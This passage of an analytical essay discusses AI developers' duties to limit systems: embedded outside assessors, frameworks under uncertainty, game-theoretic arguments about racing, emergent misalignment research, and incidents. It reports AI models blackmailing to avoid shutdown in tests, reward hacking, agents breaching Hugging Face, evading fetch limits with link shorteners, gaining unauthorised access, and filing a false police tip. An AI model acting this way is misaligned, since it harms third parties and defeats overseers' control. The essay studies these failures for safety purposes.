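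### Outside assessors

Defenders of safety frameworks can point out that the companies have published embarrassing findings, including Astra's ability to evade monitors. They can also say that nobody outside the companies has the models, data and staff to set better thresholds. But the companies' main response to the charge that they judge themselves has been to give outsiders access.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release, on the company's terms. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of this kind could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, also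 points out that much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give outside assessors the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic gave it to six METR staff in October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations:

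- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether training rewards models for subverting human control, and whether anyone would notice if a model tried. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, and sets its own priorities within that run.
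- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks on site to review how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks, is helping to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it more of a contractor than a judge.

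The assessors have less access than OpenAI promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Limiting contact with employees matters because they often know about problems that no document mentions. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

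Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's publication terms, which are a compromise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. These terms make it hard to hide a finding completely, although a reader may learn only that something is missing. Mowshowitz was glad the programme existed but thought it fell clearly short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

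Even with perfect access, an outside assessor has less power than a building inspector, who can order builders to stop work. The company's leadership still decides whether to train or release a model, so outside assessment improves the evidence for that decision but does little to change who makes it. A company that overrode its assessors would mainly risk its reputation.

### When the developer cannot measure the danger

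Everything so far depends on someone being able to measure the danger reasonably well. When no one can, the developer has to decide whether uncertainty is a reason for or against continuing, and frameworks handle this differently in different places.

OpenAI treated doubt as a reason for caution when it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. Its framework applies the same principle to models that may deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI must either find a testing method that overcomes the problem or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. A monitoring rule introduced in August applies the principle on a small scale. When the monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

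Anthropic's doubling threshold shows how the burden of proof can affect when a developer must act. Suppose METR's range of 1.3 to 3 applies to the factor in Anthropic's policy, although the baselines may differ slightly. If Anthropic had to act only when the evidence showed a factor of at least 2, it could wait until the whole range was above 2. If it had to act unless the evidence showed a factor below 2, it should have acted already, probably in August, when its private report called a doubling plausible. Anthropic's policy also counts expectations, which moves it some way towards the second, stricter rule.

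A developer who applied the stricter rule to everything would have to stop work on almost any capable system, because nobody can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A workable version would match the response to the strength of the evidence and the severity of the possible harm. Isolating a model or pausing one job for a week causes relatively little disruption and is easy to reverse, so a credible suspicion should be enough to justify it. Cancelling a model permanently should require stronger evidence. If a mistake could kill thousands of people and nobody could undo it, a developer who has doubts should wait for better tests, even though the wait may prove unnecessary.

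Frameworks are weakest on dangers that no one has thought to test for. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's policy applies only to specific dangers that the company can name and measure. The policy's main list includes only measurable dangers, so a danger that nobody can measure has no threshold and can't trigger a halt there. OpenAI studies some less developed risks, such as models that copy themselves or undermine their safeguards, and may move them to the main list later. Until it does, OpenAI can stop a training run because it is unsure whether a model has crossed a known threshold, but mostly not because it doesn't know what else the model might do.

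## The case against a special duty to limit

Companies with safety frameworks accept that they should hold a model back if it becomes dangerous enough, but some people doubt that developers have any special duty to make a system less capable or less independent than it could be. They agree that developers, like the makers of other products, should test what they sell and warn buyers about its faults. Their reasons for doubting a special duty are largely separate, so someone who rejects one may still be persuaded by another.

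### Good and bad uses

The same language model can explain a software flaw to a hospital technician who wants to repair it and to a criminal who wants to lock up the hospital's records. Both know what they intend, but the developer may see only a question about the flaw. It seems natural to put the duty on whoever has the intention, as we do with kitchen knives. The US Federal Trade Commission has reasoned similarly about multipurpose AI tools. If the developer made the model worse at security, every technician would lose its help, and the criminals might switch to another tool.

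The harm done by withholding AI's help is easy to overlook because lists of AI harms don't include the passenger who died because a human driver fell asleep, or the tenant who lost a flat because lawyers were too expensive. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives as examples resistance to self-driving cars, which it says are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Anthropic's chief executive now wants the industry to slow down, but he feels this harm too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease only a few years before there was a cure.

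The argument works when a capability's benefits outweigh the damage from its misuse. Suppose a security feature saves each of a million users $50 a year, and one of them uses it each year to do $10 million of damage. The total savings of $50 million exceed the damage, so removing the feature would leave people worse off overall. If the damage were $1 billion a year, the developer should remove it. The argument is therefore convincing for most of what a language model can do, but weak for the few abilities that could let one person kill thousands.

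It also assumes that somebody chooses how the system is used. A cook chooses every cut of the knife, but a person who gives an agent a goal leaves many of the choices to the agent. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, for example. Even when a user has bad intentions, the developer's choices still matter. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Similarly, a pharmacist who sells poison to strangers without asking questions is partly to blame for any poisonings that result.

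Developers can also aim limits more narrowly. In the invented example, the developer could check identities and offer the feature only to people who repair software for a living, which would keep most of the benefit. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes research on a more precise method, which confines knowledge with both good and dangerous uses to separate modules of a language model. A developer could then switch a module on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else. A talented amateur with no employer might still fail the identity check, but narrow limits weaken the complaint that limits punish everyone for the crimes of a few.

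### Training conduct instead of limiting ability

Some people think developers should make AI safer by shaping what a system is inclined to do, not by limiting its ability. This is how we treat surgeons, whom we want to be as skilled as possible while we rely on their training and character to make them use that skill well.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents describing how they want their models to behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models. According to *Claude's new constitution*, the company replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. OpenAI made a similar change to its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out five values: faithfulness to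 human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Both companies made these changes because nobody can list in advance everything a learning system will do, which is also the usual reason for wanting limits.

The approach works only if good conduct carries over to situations outside the model's training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic. Earlier Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training, then measured how often it committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime.

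| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with this reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

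The last result is the most encouraging. In those training examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the AI gave careful advice. The AI faced no temptation and used no tools, yet the training changed what Claude did when Claude was tempted. It also improved Claude's results on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

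In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another test, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Seven months later, a colleague at the same company was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

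These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious method, training on near-copies of the test, raised the model's test score but didn't improve its results on separate audits. They warn that this is risky because it hides a problem from testers without doing much to solve it. Their better methods worked on a small number of invented situations, mostly with small and medium-sized models, and they don't claim these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. Lindsey made a general judgment about a wider range of behaviour and gave no rate to compare with theirs.

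There is also some evidence from outside Anthropic. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI study in which training for traits such as truthfulness had also improved models' broader behaviour. They succeeded with one open model but got much weaker results with others, perhaps because their training data was not good enough for newer models. So training for good traits sometimes improves other behaviour too, but developers can't yet predict when it will.

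A model trained to behave well keeps its dangerous abilities, which can still be used if the training fails in an unfamiliar situation or someone tricks the model. OpenAI's Astra refused most, but not all, attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. A model that had never learned to attack computers would have been little help to anyone who got past its refusals.

Both companies also keep some limits on autonomy. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to put safety above its other aims when they conflict, which for now means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Its reason is that training may have left Claude with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. OpenAI likewise wants its models to serve what people value within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher writing as evhub (2025) calls most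 current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. Developers can work on a model's character and still keep outside checks, just as hospitals count the sponges after an operation however much they trust the surgeon.

### Restraint when rivals continue

A developer may accept that limits would make the world safer and still see no point in limiting its own system, because customers would move to a rival that would build the dangerous system anyway. The cautious developer would also lose the money and influence it needed to make things better. Amodei adds that refusing to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. If so, restraint by the most careful developers could do harm by putting less careful ones in the lead.

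In a simple game, developers A and B each choose whether to limit their systems or race ahead, in a market worth 10 (the numbers are invented). If they make the same choice, they earn 5 each, but if only one races, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. Racing also creates a risk of accidents, which would hurt both companies by turning the public against AI, so each company that races reduces each company's earnings by 2.

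| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whether B limits (6 instead of 5) or races (1 instead of 0). B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, though each would have got 5 if both had limited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Restraint can still be rational if accidents are expensive enough. Let H be the accident cost that a racing company imposes on each of the two companies. A company that races gains 3 in sales and loses H, whatever its rival does. In the table H is 2, so each company does better by racing. If H were 4, a company facing a racing rival would get −2 by limiting its systems and −3 by racing, so it should limit them even if its rival doesn't. This may be part of why OpenAI paused some of its training in August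 2026 without waiting for its rivals.

Restraint can also pay when companies expect to meet again. Suppose H is 2 and each company limits its systems until the other races, and then races forever. A company that breaks the truce gets 6 once and 1 in every later round, while one that keeps it gets 5 every time. If p is the chance that another round follows, keeping the truce is at least as good when

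5 / (1 − p) ≥ 6 + p / (1 − p)

which means when p is at least 0.2. AI companies release new models several times a year, so p seems high enough. But the truce works only if each company can see what the other is doing, and a company can train a model in secret for months. It also fails if one company thinks it could win permanently in a single round.

In both versions so far, A's restraint does some good even if B races, because it halves the harm from accidents. The claim that restraint "achieves nothing" is true only when one reckless developer can do all the damage. Suppose each company loses 4 whether one of them races or both do. A should then limit its systems if B does (for a payoff of 5 instead of 4), but race if B races (1 instead of −2). Each company would hold back if it could be sure the other would too, so the most useful thing A can do is find a way for each to check what the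 other is training. This version fits the fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence better than it fits ordinary accidents.

These payoffs cover only what the companies gain and lose, and a duty also has to take account of the effects on everyone else. If each company that races puts the public at additional risk, a rival doing the same is a poor excuse. A factory can't justify dumping waste in a river by pointing to another factory upstream. The worry about authoritarian powers is more serious, but it depends on how large a lead the careful developers have and how much of it they would lose. Amodei himself concludes that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

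### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

Competitors could escape a prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to hold back, but such an agreement may be illegal. On September 12, 2026, the day Amodei published his essay, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, publicly expressed agreement with it. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which made the subscriptions less valuable. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

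The suit also cites a statement that senior employees of several AI companies signed in July, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers don't object if a company slows down by itself, or if companies ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. In terms of the game, they would let A limit its own systems and let the law limit both companies, but they would not let A and B agree to limit their systems. Praising a rival's essay does not obviously amount to an agreement, and the subscribers would have to prove that it did.

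Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that he would never agree to one, because the companies could use it to collude and stifle competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown would tend to protect whoever is ahead. Even if Amodei is entirely sincere, it would be unwise to let the leading companies set the pace for everyone.

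A law could change the payoffs without a private deal. If a government fined each company that raced 2, the payoff from racing in the original table would fall from 6 to 4 against a rival that limits, and from 1 to −1 against a rival that races. Limiting would then be the better choice in both cases. The argument from competition therefore supports common rules more than it supports leaving developers unlimited, although one country's fine would not reach a developer in another country.

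### Resilience

A limit constrains only the developers who obey it. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient to harm from their use. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records, for example, can recover from an attack no matter which model, if any, the attacker used. Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad set of defences against AI risks and call resilience the most neglected of them.

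In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected treating it as something like a separate species. They think that how quickly AI transforms society depends less on the capability of models than on people and organisations, which change slowly. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know how regulators could make the testing faster and more efficient, and they think that people who concentrate on slowing down AI tend to neglect such questions.

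Resilience has become a popular cause. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to it. The money could do a lot of good. But treating resilience as the answer to dangerous models is also convenient for developers, because it leaves the preparation to everyone else.

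The main difficulty is that preparation takes time. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in a hospital's software in a day, but the hospital needs a month to install the repair. The developer could protect the hospital by giving the model to the software's maker first and delaying general release until hospitals had installed the repair. This temporary limit on access makes resilience possible. Kapoor and colleagues would probably not object, since they accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time" and mainly oppose people who want to preserve the status quo for its own sake.

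Resilience also moves much of the cost from developers to people who never chose the risk. A small town's water company has to pay for better security because someone else released a better hacking tool. Some harms are hard to withstand however much is spent on defences. Vaccines and ventilation would reduce the deaths from an engineered virus, but the deaths that still occurred could not be reversed. A reasonable compromise would be to tie the strength of the limits to the state of the defences, so that developers could relax a limit once hospitals, banks and water companies were ready.

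### The interests of the system itself

A few philosophers think that limits could also wrong the system. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2020) argue that anyone who creates an AI that deserves as much moral consideration as a human being should design it to have self-respect and leave it free to explore values other than the ones its makers gave it. They especially worry that people will make AI that cheerfully sacrifices itself for their benefit, such as a space probe that longs to fly into the sun. The probe's enthusiasm would not make this acceptable, just as a daughter's enjoyment would not excuse parents who brought her up to believe that she existed only to serve them.

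Several kinds of limit could be objectionable on these grounds. A developer might keep an AI too unintelligent to question its position, or give it too little autonomy to find out what it wanted. Training an AI to behave in certain ways is open to the same objection. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' fictional tests, a company was about to shut down an AI that could have blackmailed an employee to prevent it. After training, Claude refused to use blackmail and concluded that the shutdown was a legitimate business decision that it should accept. This is an excellent result if Claude is a tool. If Claude were a person, its refusal would still be admirable, but it would be disturbing that its makers had trained it to accept its own end so calmly. Some of the researchers' training stories are closer to what Schwitzgebel and Garza want, because they portray AIs that set healthy boundaries and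 cope well with self-criticism.

Nobody has shown that any current system has the moral status the argument requires. Anthropic says it is uncertain about Claude's moral status, while the harm that a badly controlled agent can do to people is already familiar. Even full moral status would not rule out every limit. Junior doctors work under supervision and may not prescribe certain drugs alone, and most keep their self-respect. A limit would be wrong if it protected no one, or if it stayed in place after the AI had shown that it could be trusted.

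Schwitzgebel and Garza also think developers should avoid building an AI when theories of consciousness and ethics disagree sharply about what we would owe it. A developer who followed this advice would not build a system that might or might not be a person, which is a stricter limit than most safety campaigners ask for.

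## Whether developers can foresee what a learning system will do

These five views differ partly on the factual question of how much a developer can know about a system's behaviour before it runs. Matthias argued that the makers of learning machines cannot predict what they will do, while Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky argued that Microsoft should have expected trouble from Tay. Both claims could be right because they concern different kinds of prediction.

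### Kinds and instances

Foreseeing an instance means expecting a particular event, such as an agent paying a particular forged invoice. Foreseeing a kind means expecting events of a general type, without knowing when they will happen or exactly what form they will take. A restaurant owner can't say which customer will slip on a wet floor, but knows that people do slip, so they put out a warning sign.

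Developers must be able to foresee a fairly specific kind of harm before they can have a duty to guard against it. The prediction that "the agent may send false information through a stranger's web form" helps them choose a test and a precaution, but "the system may do something harmful" is too vague for either.

Matthias's argument depends on developers being unable to foresee particular harms, since his elevator manufacturer could expect long waits in general but not the executive's. People who hold designers responsible for whatever their systems learn think it is enough to foresee the kind of harm. Companies with safety frameworks mostly act on kinds of danger that they can both foresee and measure. Supporters of a cap on intelligence worry that a very capable system will find ways to do harm that nobody has thought of, so they want a limit that doesn't depend on identifying the dangers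 in advance.

A duty to take precautions can't sensibly require foreseeing the particular instance of harm, because hardly anyone would ever have such a duty. A restaurant owner needs a wet-floor sign because nobody knows who will slip. It is enough to foresee the kind of harm, and courts apply a similar test in negligence cases. Failing to foresee the instance may still reduce how much blame is fair afterwards, but the duty to take precautions depends on how often the harm that learning systems cause is of a kind their developers already knew about.

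### Emergent misalignment

Developers can fail to foresee a whole kind of behaviour, and the clearest experimental example is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several language models, meaning they trained finished models further on a narrower set of examples. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the examples showed an assistant responding with code that contained security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise disturbing answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model made for programming.

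Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models on secure code and on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Neither group changed in this way. The educational comparison shows that flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause the change. The models that did change may have learned something about the sort of assistant that gives people flawed code for no good reason, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested.

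Researchers already knew that fine-tuning could make a model more willing to carry out harmful requests. A developer who knew this would have foreseen that failure and tested whether the model still refused such requests, but might never have checked whether its answers to ordinary questions had become nasty.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), a follow-up study, suggests that developers can often avoid the problem now that they know about it. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models when they repeated the training with different random starting points. Larger models were more susceptible. They tested the models at intervals during fine-tuning and found that the broad misbehaviour appeared after a model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. A developer could therefore stop training early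 and keep most of its intended benefit. When they fine-tuned models on medical material instead of code, stopping early prevented broader untruthfulness in 67% of cases.

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of poor training practice. That seems too optimistic for the medical cases, since stopping early did not work in a third of them, and the link with size is a bad sign for the largest models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules for one narrow task and found no successful run that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. The two results may still be compatible, since a model that has "nearly" finished learning still has a little to learn, and a developer who insists on that last bit of performance may have to accept the misalignment.

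Zhang and colleagues also came closer to real foresight by predicting how well aligned models' answers to different questions would be after narrow fine-tuning. They based the predictions on the models' internal activity, recorded before the fine-tuning as the models processed the test questions. A developer might use this method to identify the riskiest questions before fine-tuning, but only among questions that somebody has already thought to ask.

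The size of the effect is hard to measure. Researchers usually have another model judge each answer and count the answers that fall below a cut-off. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work showing that the measured rate changes a lot when different judges or cut-offs are applied to the same answers, and that the usual measure can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. It proposes comparing each model with its earlier version, and with a copy fine-tuned on matched harmless data, across eight kinds of misbehaviour. These measurement problems may also explain part of the disagreement about how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* calls it robust across model families, while Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only a small minority of open models.

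### Failures too rare to show up in tests

Even when a developer knows what kind of failure to look for, the failure may be too rare to appear in a test. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in one task out of 100,000, and each task is independent of the others. The chance that a test of 10,000 tasks shows no failure at all is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

so the agent would pass about 90% of the time. Customers might then give it a million tasks, which would bring about ten failures.

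| Number of tasks | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |

The developer doesn't know the true failure rate and has to estimate it from tests. If 10,000 tasks produce no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million tasks would produce about 300 failures. Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm, which could range from the nuisance of 300 badly formatted spreadsheets to the catastrophe of 300 wrong doses of a drug.

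Testers can improve the odds by looking for failures where they are most likely. If one kind of task makes the failure 100 times more common, 10,000 tasks of that kind should produce about ten failures. OpenAI found a difference of this size after the Hugging Face incident. A model's tendency to attack the systems around it could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get. A test with that software and those instructions could therefore have missed what a test without them would have shown. But testers need some idea of the kind of failure before they can choose conditions that bring it out.

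Real failure rates also depend heavily on what one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company thought Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A fourth incident, from January 2026, was in transcripts the search had overlooked, and Anthropic did not find it until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe.

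Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither figure is a proper failure rate, because one incident may involve several transcripts, and most of the 481 million probably gave Claude no opportunity to attack anybody. A developer who quoted the second figure to customers would therefore probably reassure them too much. The incidents also depended on a human mistake, because Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests.

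### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the US.

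A false tip sent to the Philadelphia police shows the difference between foreseeing a kind of behavior and foreseeing a particular instance of it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder that had a form for sending tips to the police. It submitted an anonymous message claiming to recall someone "matching the description" in the area, though the website gave no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it.

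Anthropic could have foreseen that the model would submit false information, although nobody could have predicted a false murder tip. A model that performs example tasks on random web pages will encounter many forms and have to invent something to put in them. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. Those instructions show that its staff had thought about how an agent might misbehave on a stranger's website.

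Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, according to TechCrunch, which Bot Mutiny cites. That was 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives October 7 as the date the company told the police, while Anthropic's own account gives October 8. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Slow detection also makes failures harder to foresee, because a developer can't learn from a failure it hasn't noticed. An agent that failed once in 100,000 tasks and did a million tasks a month would fail about 24 times in 72 days.

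Anthropic attributed most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. It thought the false tip was different, since Claude seemed only to be producing sample content, but said this view might change. It judged that the cases it found had caused little harm.

The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It moved some public evaluations offline, stopped others, began moving its internal agents to more tightly contained systems, and changed its training. It also built tools that blocked every case in the report in its tests. Because the engineers already knew these cases when they built the tools, a test on cases they had never seen would give stronger evidence that the tools work.

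### Warning signs before the Hugging Face incident

People at OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that an agent was leaving messages for other agents in an unapproved way and that agents had reached the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged related activity on June 27, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. On July 5, OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage. The leaders who handled it did not know how significant the earlier observations were. They fixed the problems they could see, the evaluations resumed, and the intrusion followed within a week.

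Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote soon after the incident that AI developers had long expected one like it. OpenAI says that reward hacking was a main cause, and cites an example from a decade earlier. Some people at the company had already seen early forms of the behaviour in these models. OpenAI's difficulty was that what they knew either didn't reach the people who could stop the tests or didn't seem important enough when it did.

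It's easy to be unfair about this in hindsight. OpenAI said in its technical report, which Axios quotes, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its own summary, published the same day, it said they "should have". "Should have" seems right for the observations in May, because when agents reach the internet against the rules, the controls have already failed. The June alert is harder to judge without knowing how many similar alerts the staff had investigated that month and found to be harmless. If there were only two, the staff should probably have stopped the evaluation, but if there were 2,000, the main fault may lie with whoever designed the alerts.

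OpenAI already had monitors that could detect this kind of behaviour by reading its models' chains of thought, but it had not run them on these evaluations, where the models had the fewest safeguards. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be slightly too favourable, because OpenAI has improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

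### What developers owe once they know the kind

Once a developer knows about a kind of harmful behaviour, it has a duty to test for it and can no longer excuse a particular case as unexpected. Anthropic argues, in research on agents that altered records or hid changes to code, that concrete examples let other developers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. OpenAI ran such a test to see whether Astra would cheat on very hard hacking tasks, but it already had the material for one before the Hugging Face incident. The evaluation its agents were attempting had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had answered correctly by then, and OpenAI later found that these unsolved tasks had contributed substantially to the agents' behaviour.

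Since tests miss rare failures, the developer also has to watch the system while it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that looks for attempts to escape from a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. The program blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Such monitoring matters most in internal tests, where models often run without their usual safeguards.

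The team that sees the behaviour should tell whoever can stop the system. The company should tell anyone the system has affected, as well as other developers, whose models may have similar faults. Bot Mutiny cites a report in The Verge that Google's Gemini guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a security test in May 2026, and that Google didn't disclose this until a newspaper asked about it in September. Google says the model stopped each time. If Google had told other developers in May, OpenAI's staff might have taken their own warning signs more seriously, though nobody can know that.

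Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the system. OpenAI's new rules set a 30-minute limit for checking the most serious alerts, and they specify who may halt a run and who may approve restarting it.

If nobody has thought of a kind of behaviour, developers can prepare for it only with general precautions, such as restricting what the system can access or releasing it to a few users first. How strict these precautions should be depends partly on how often new kinds of behaviour appear.

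### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Among recent cases, emergent misalignment surprised researchers, while developers had good reason to expect the kind of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face incident and in most of Anthropic's cases. But companies mostly find the kinds of behaviour they look for. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts began by selecting those with signs of internet access, so it would probably have missed a model that did harm in some other way.

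Predictions written down beforehand would be better evidence. Before training a model, a developer could give an outside assessor a list of the kinds of harmful behaviour it expects, each specific enough to test. The assessor would have to reject entries as vague as "the model may be misused", because entries that broad would match almost any harm. A year later the assessor could compare the list with everything that went wrong, including harm reported by users and other outsiders. If nearly all the serious harm was on the list, it would be reasonable to base developers' duties on known kinds of behaviour. If a third of it was missing, the case for broad limits on capability or autonomy would be much stronger.

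Companies could also publish how many internal warnings they received and how many were followed by real harm, so that outsiders could judge whether staff had ignored a clear warning or missed one among thousands. Researchers studying emergent misalignment could predict how a new training dataset will change a model they haven't studied, and publish the prediction before they train the model.

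## Whether technical limits hold and what they cost

A limit that doesn't depend on predicting a system's behaviour is useful only if it holds, and developers will accept it only if the system is still worth using. A developer first decides what a model may learn, then what it can access, and then how long it may work without a person involved. Evidence now exists on each decision, though much of it comes from small models or from companies testing their own products.

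### Filtering what a model reads

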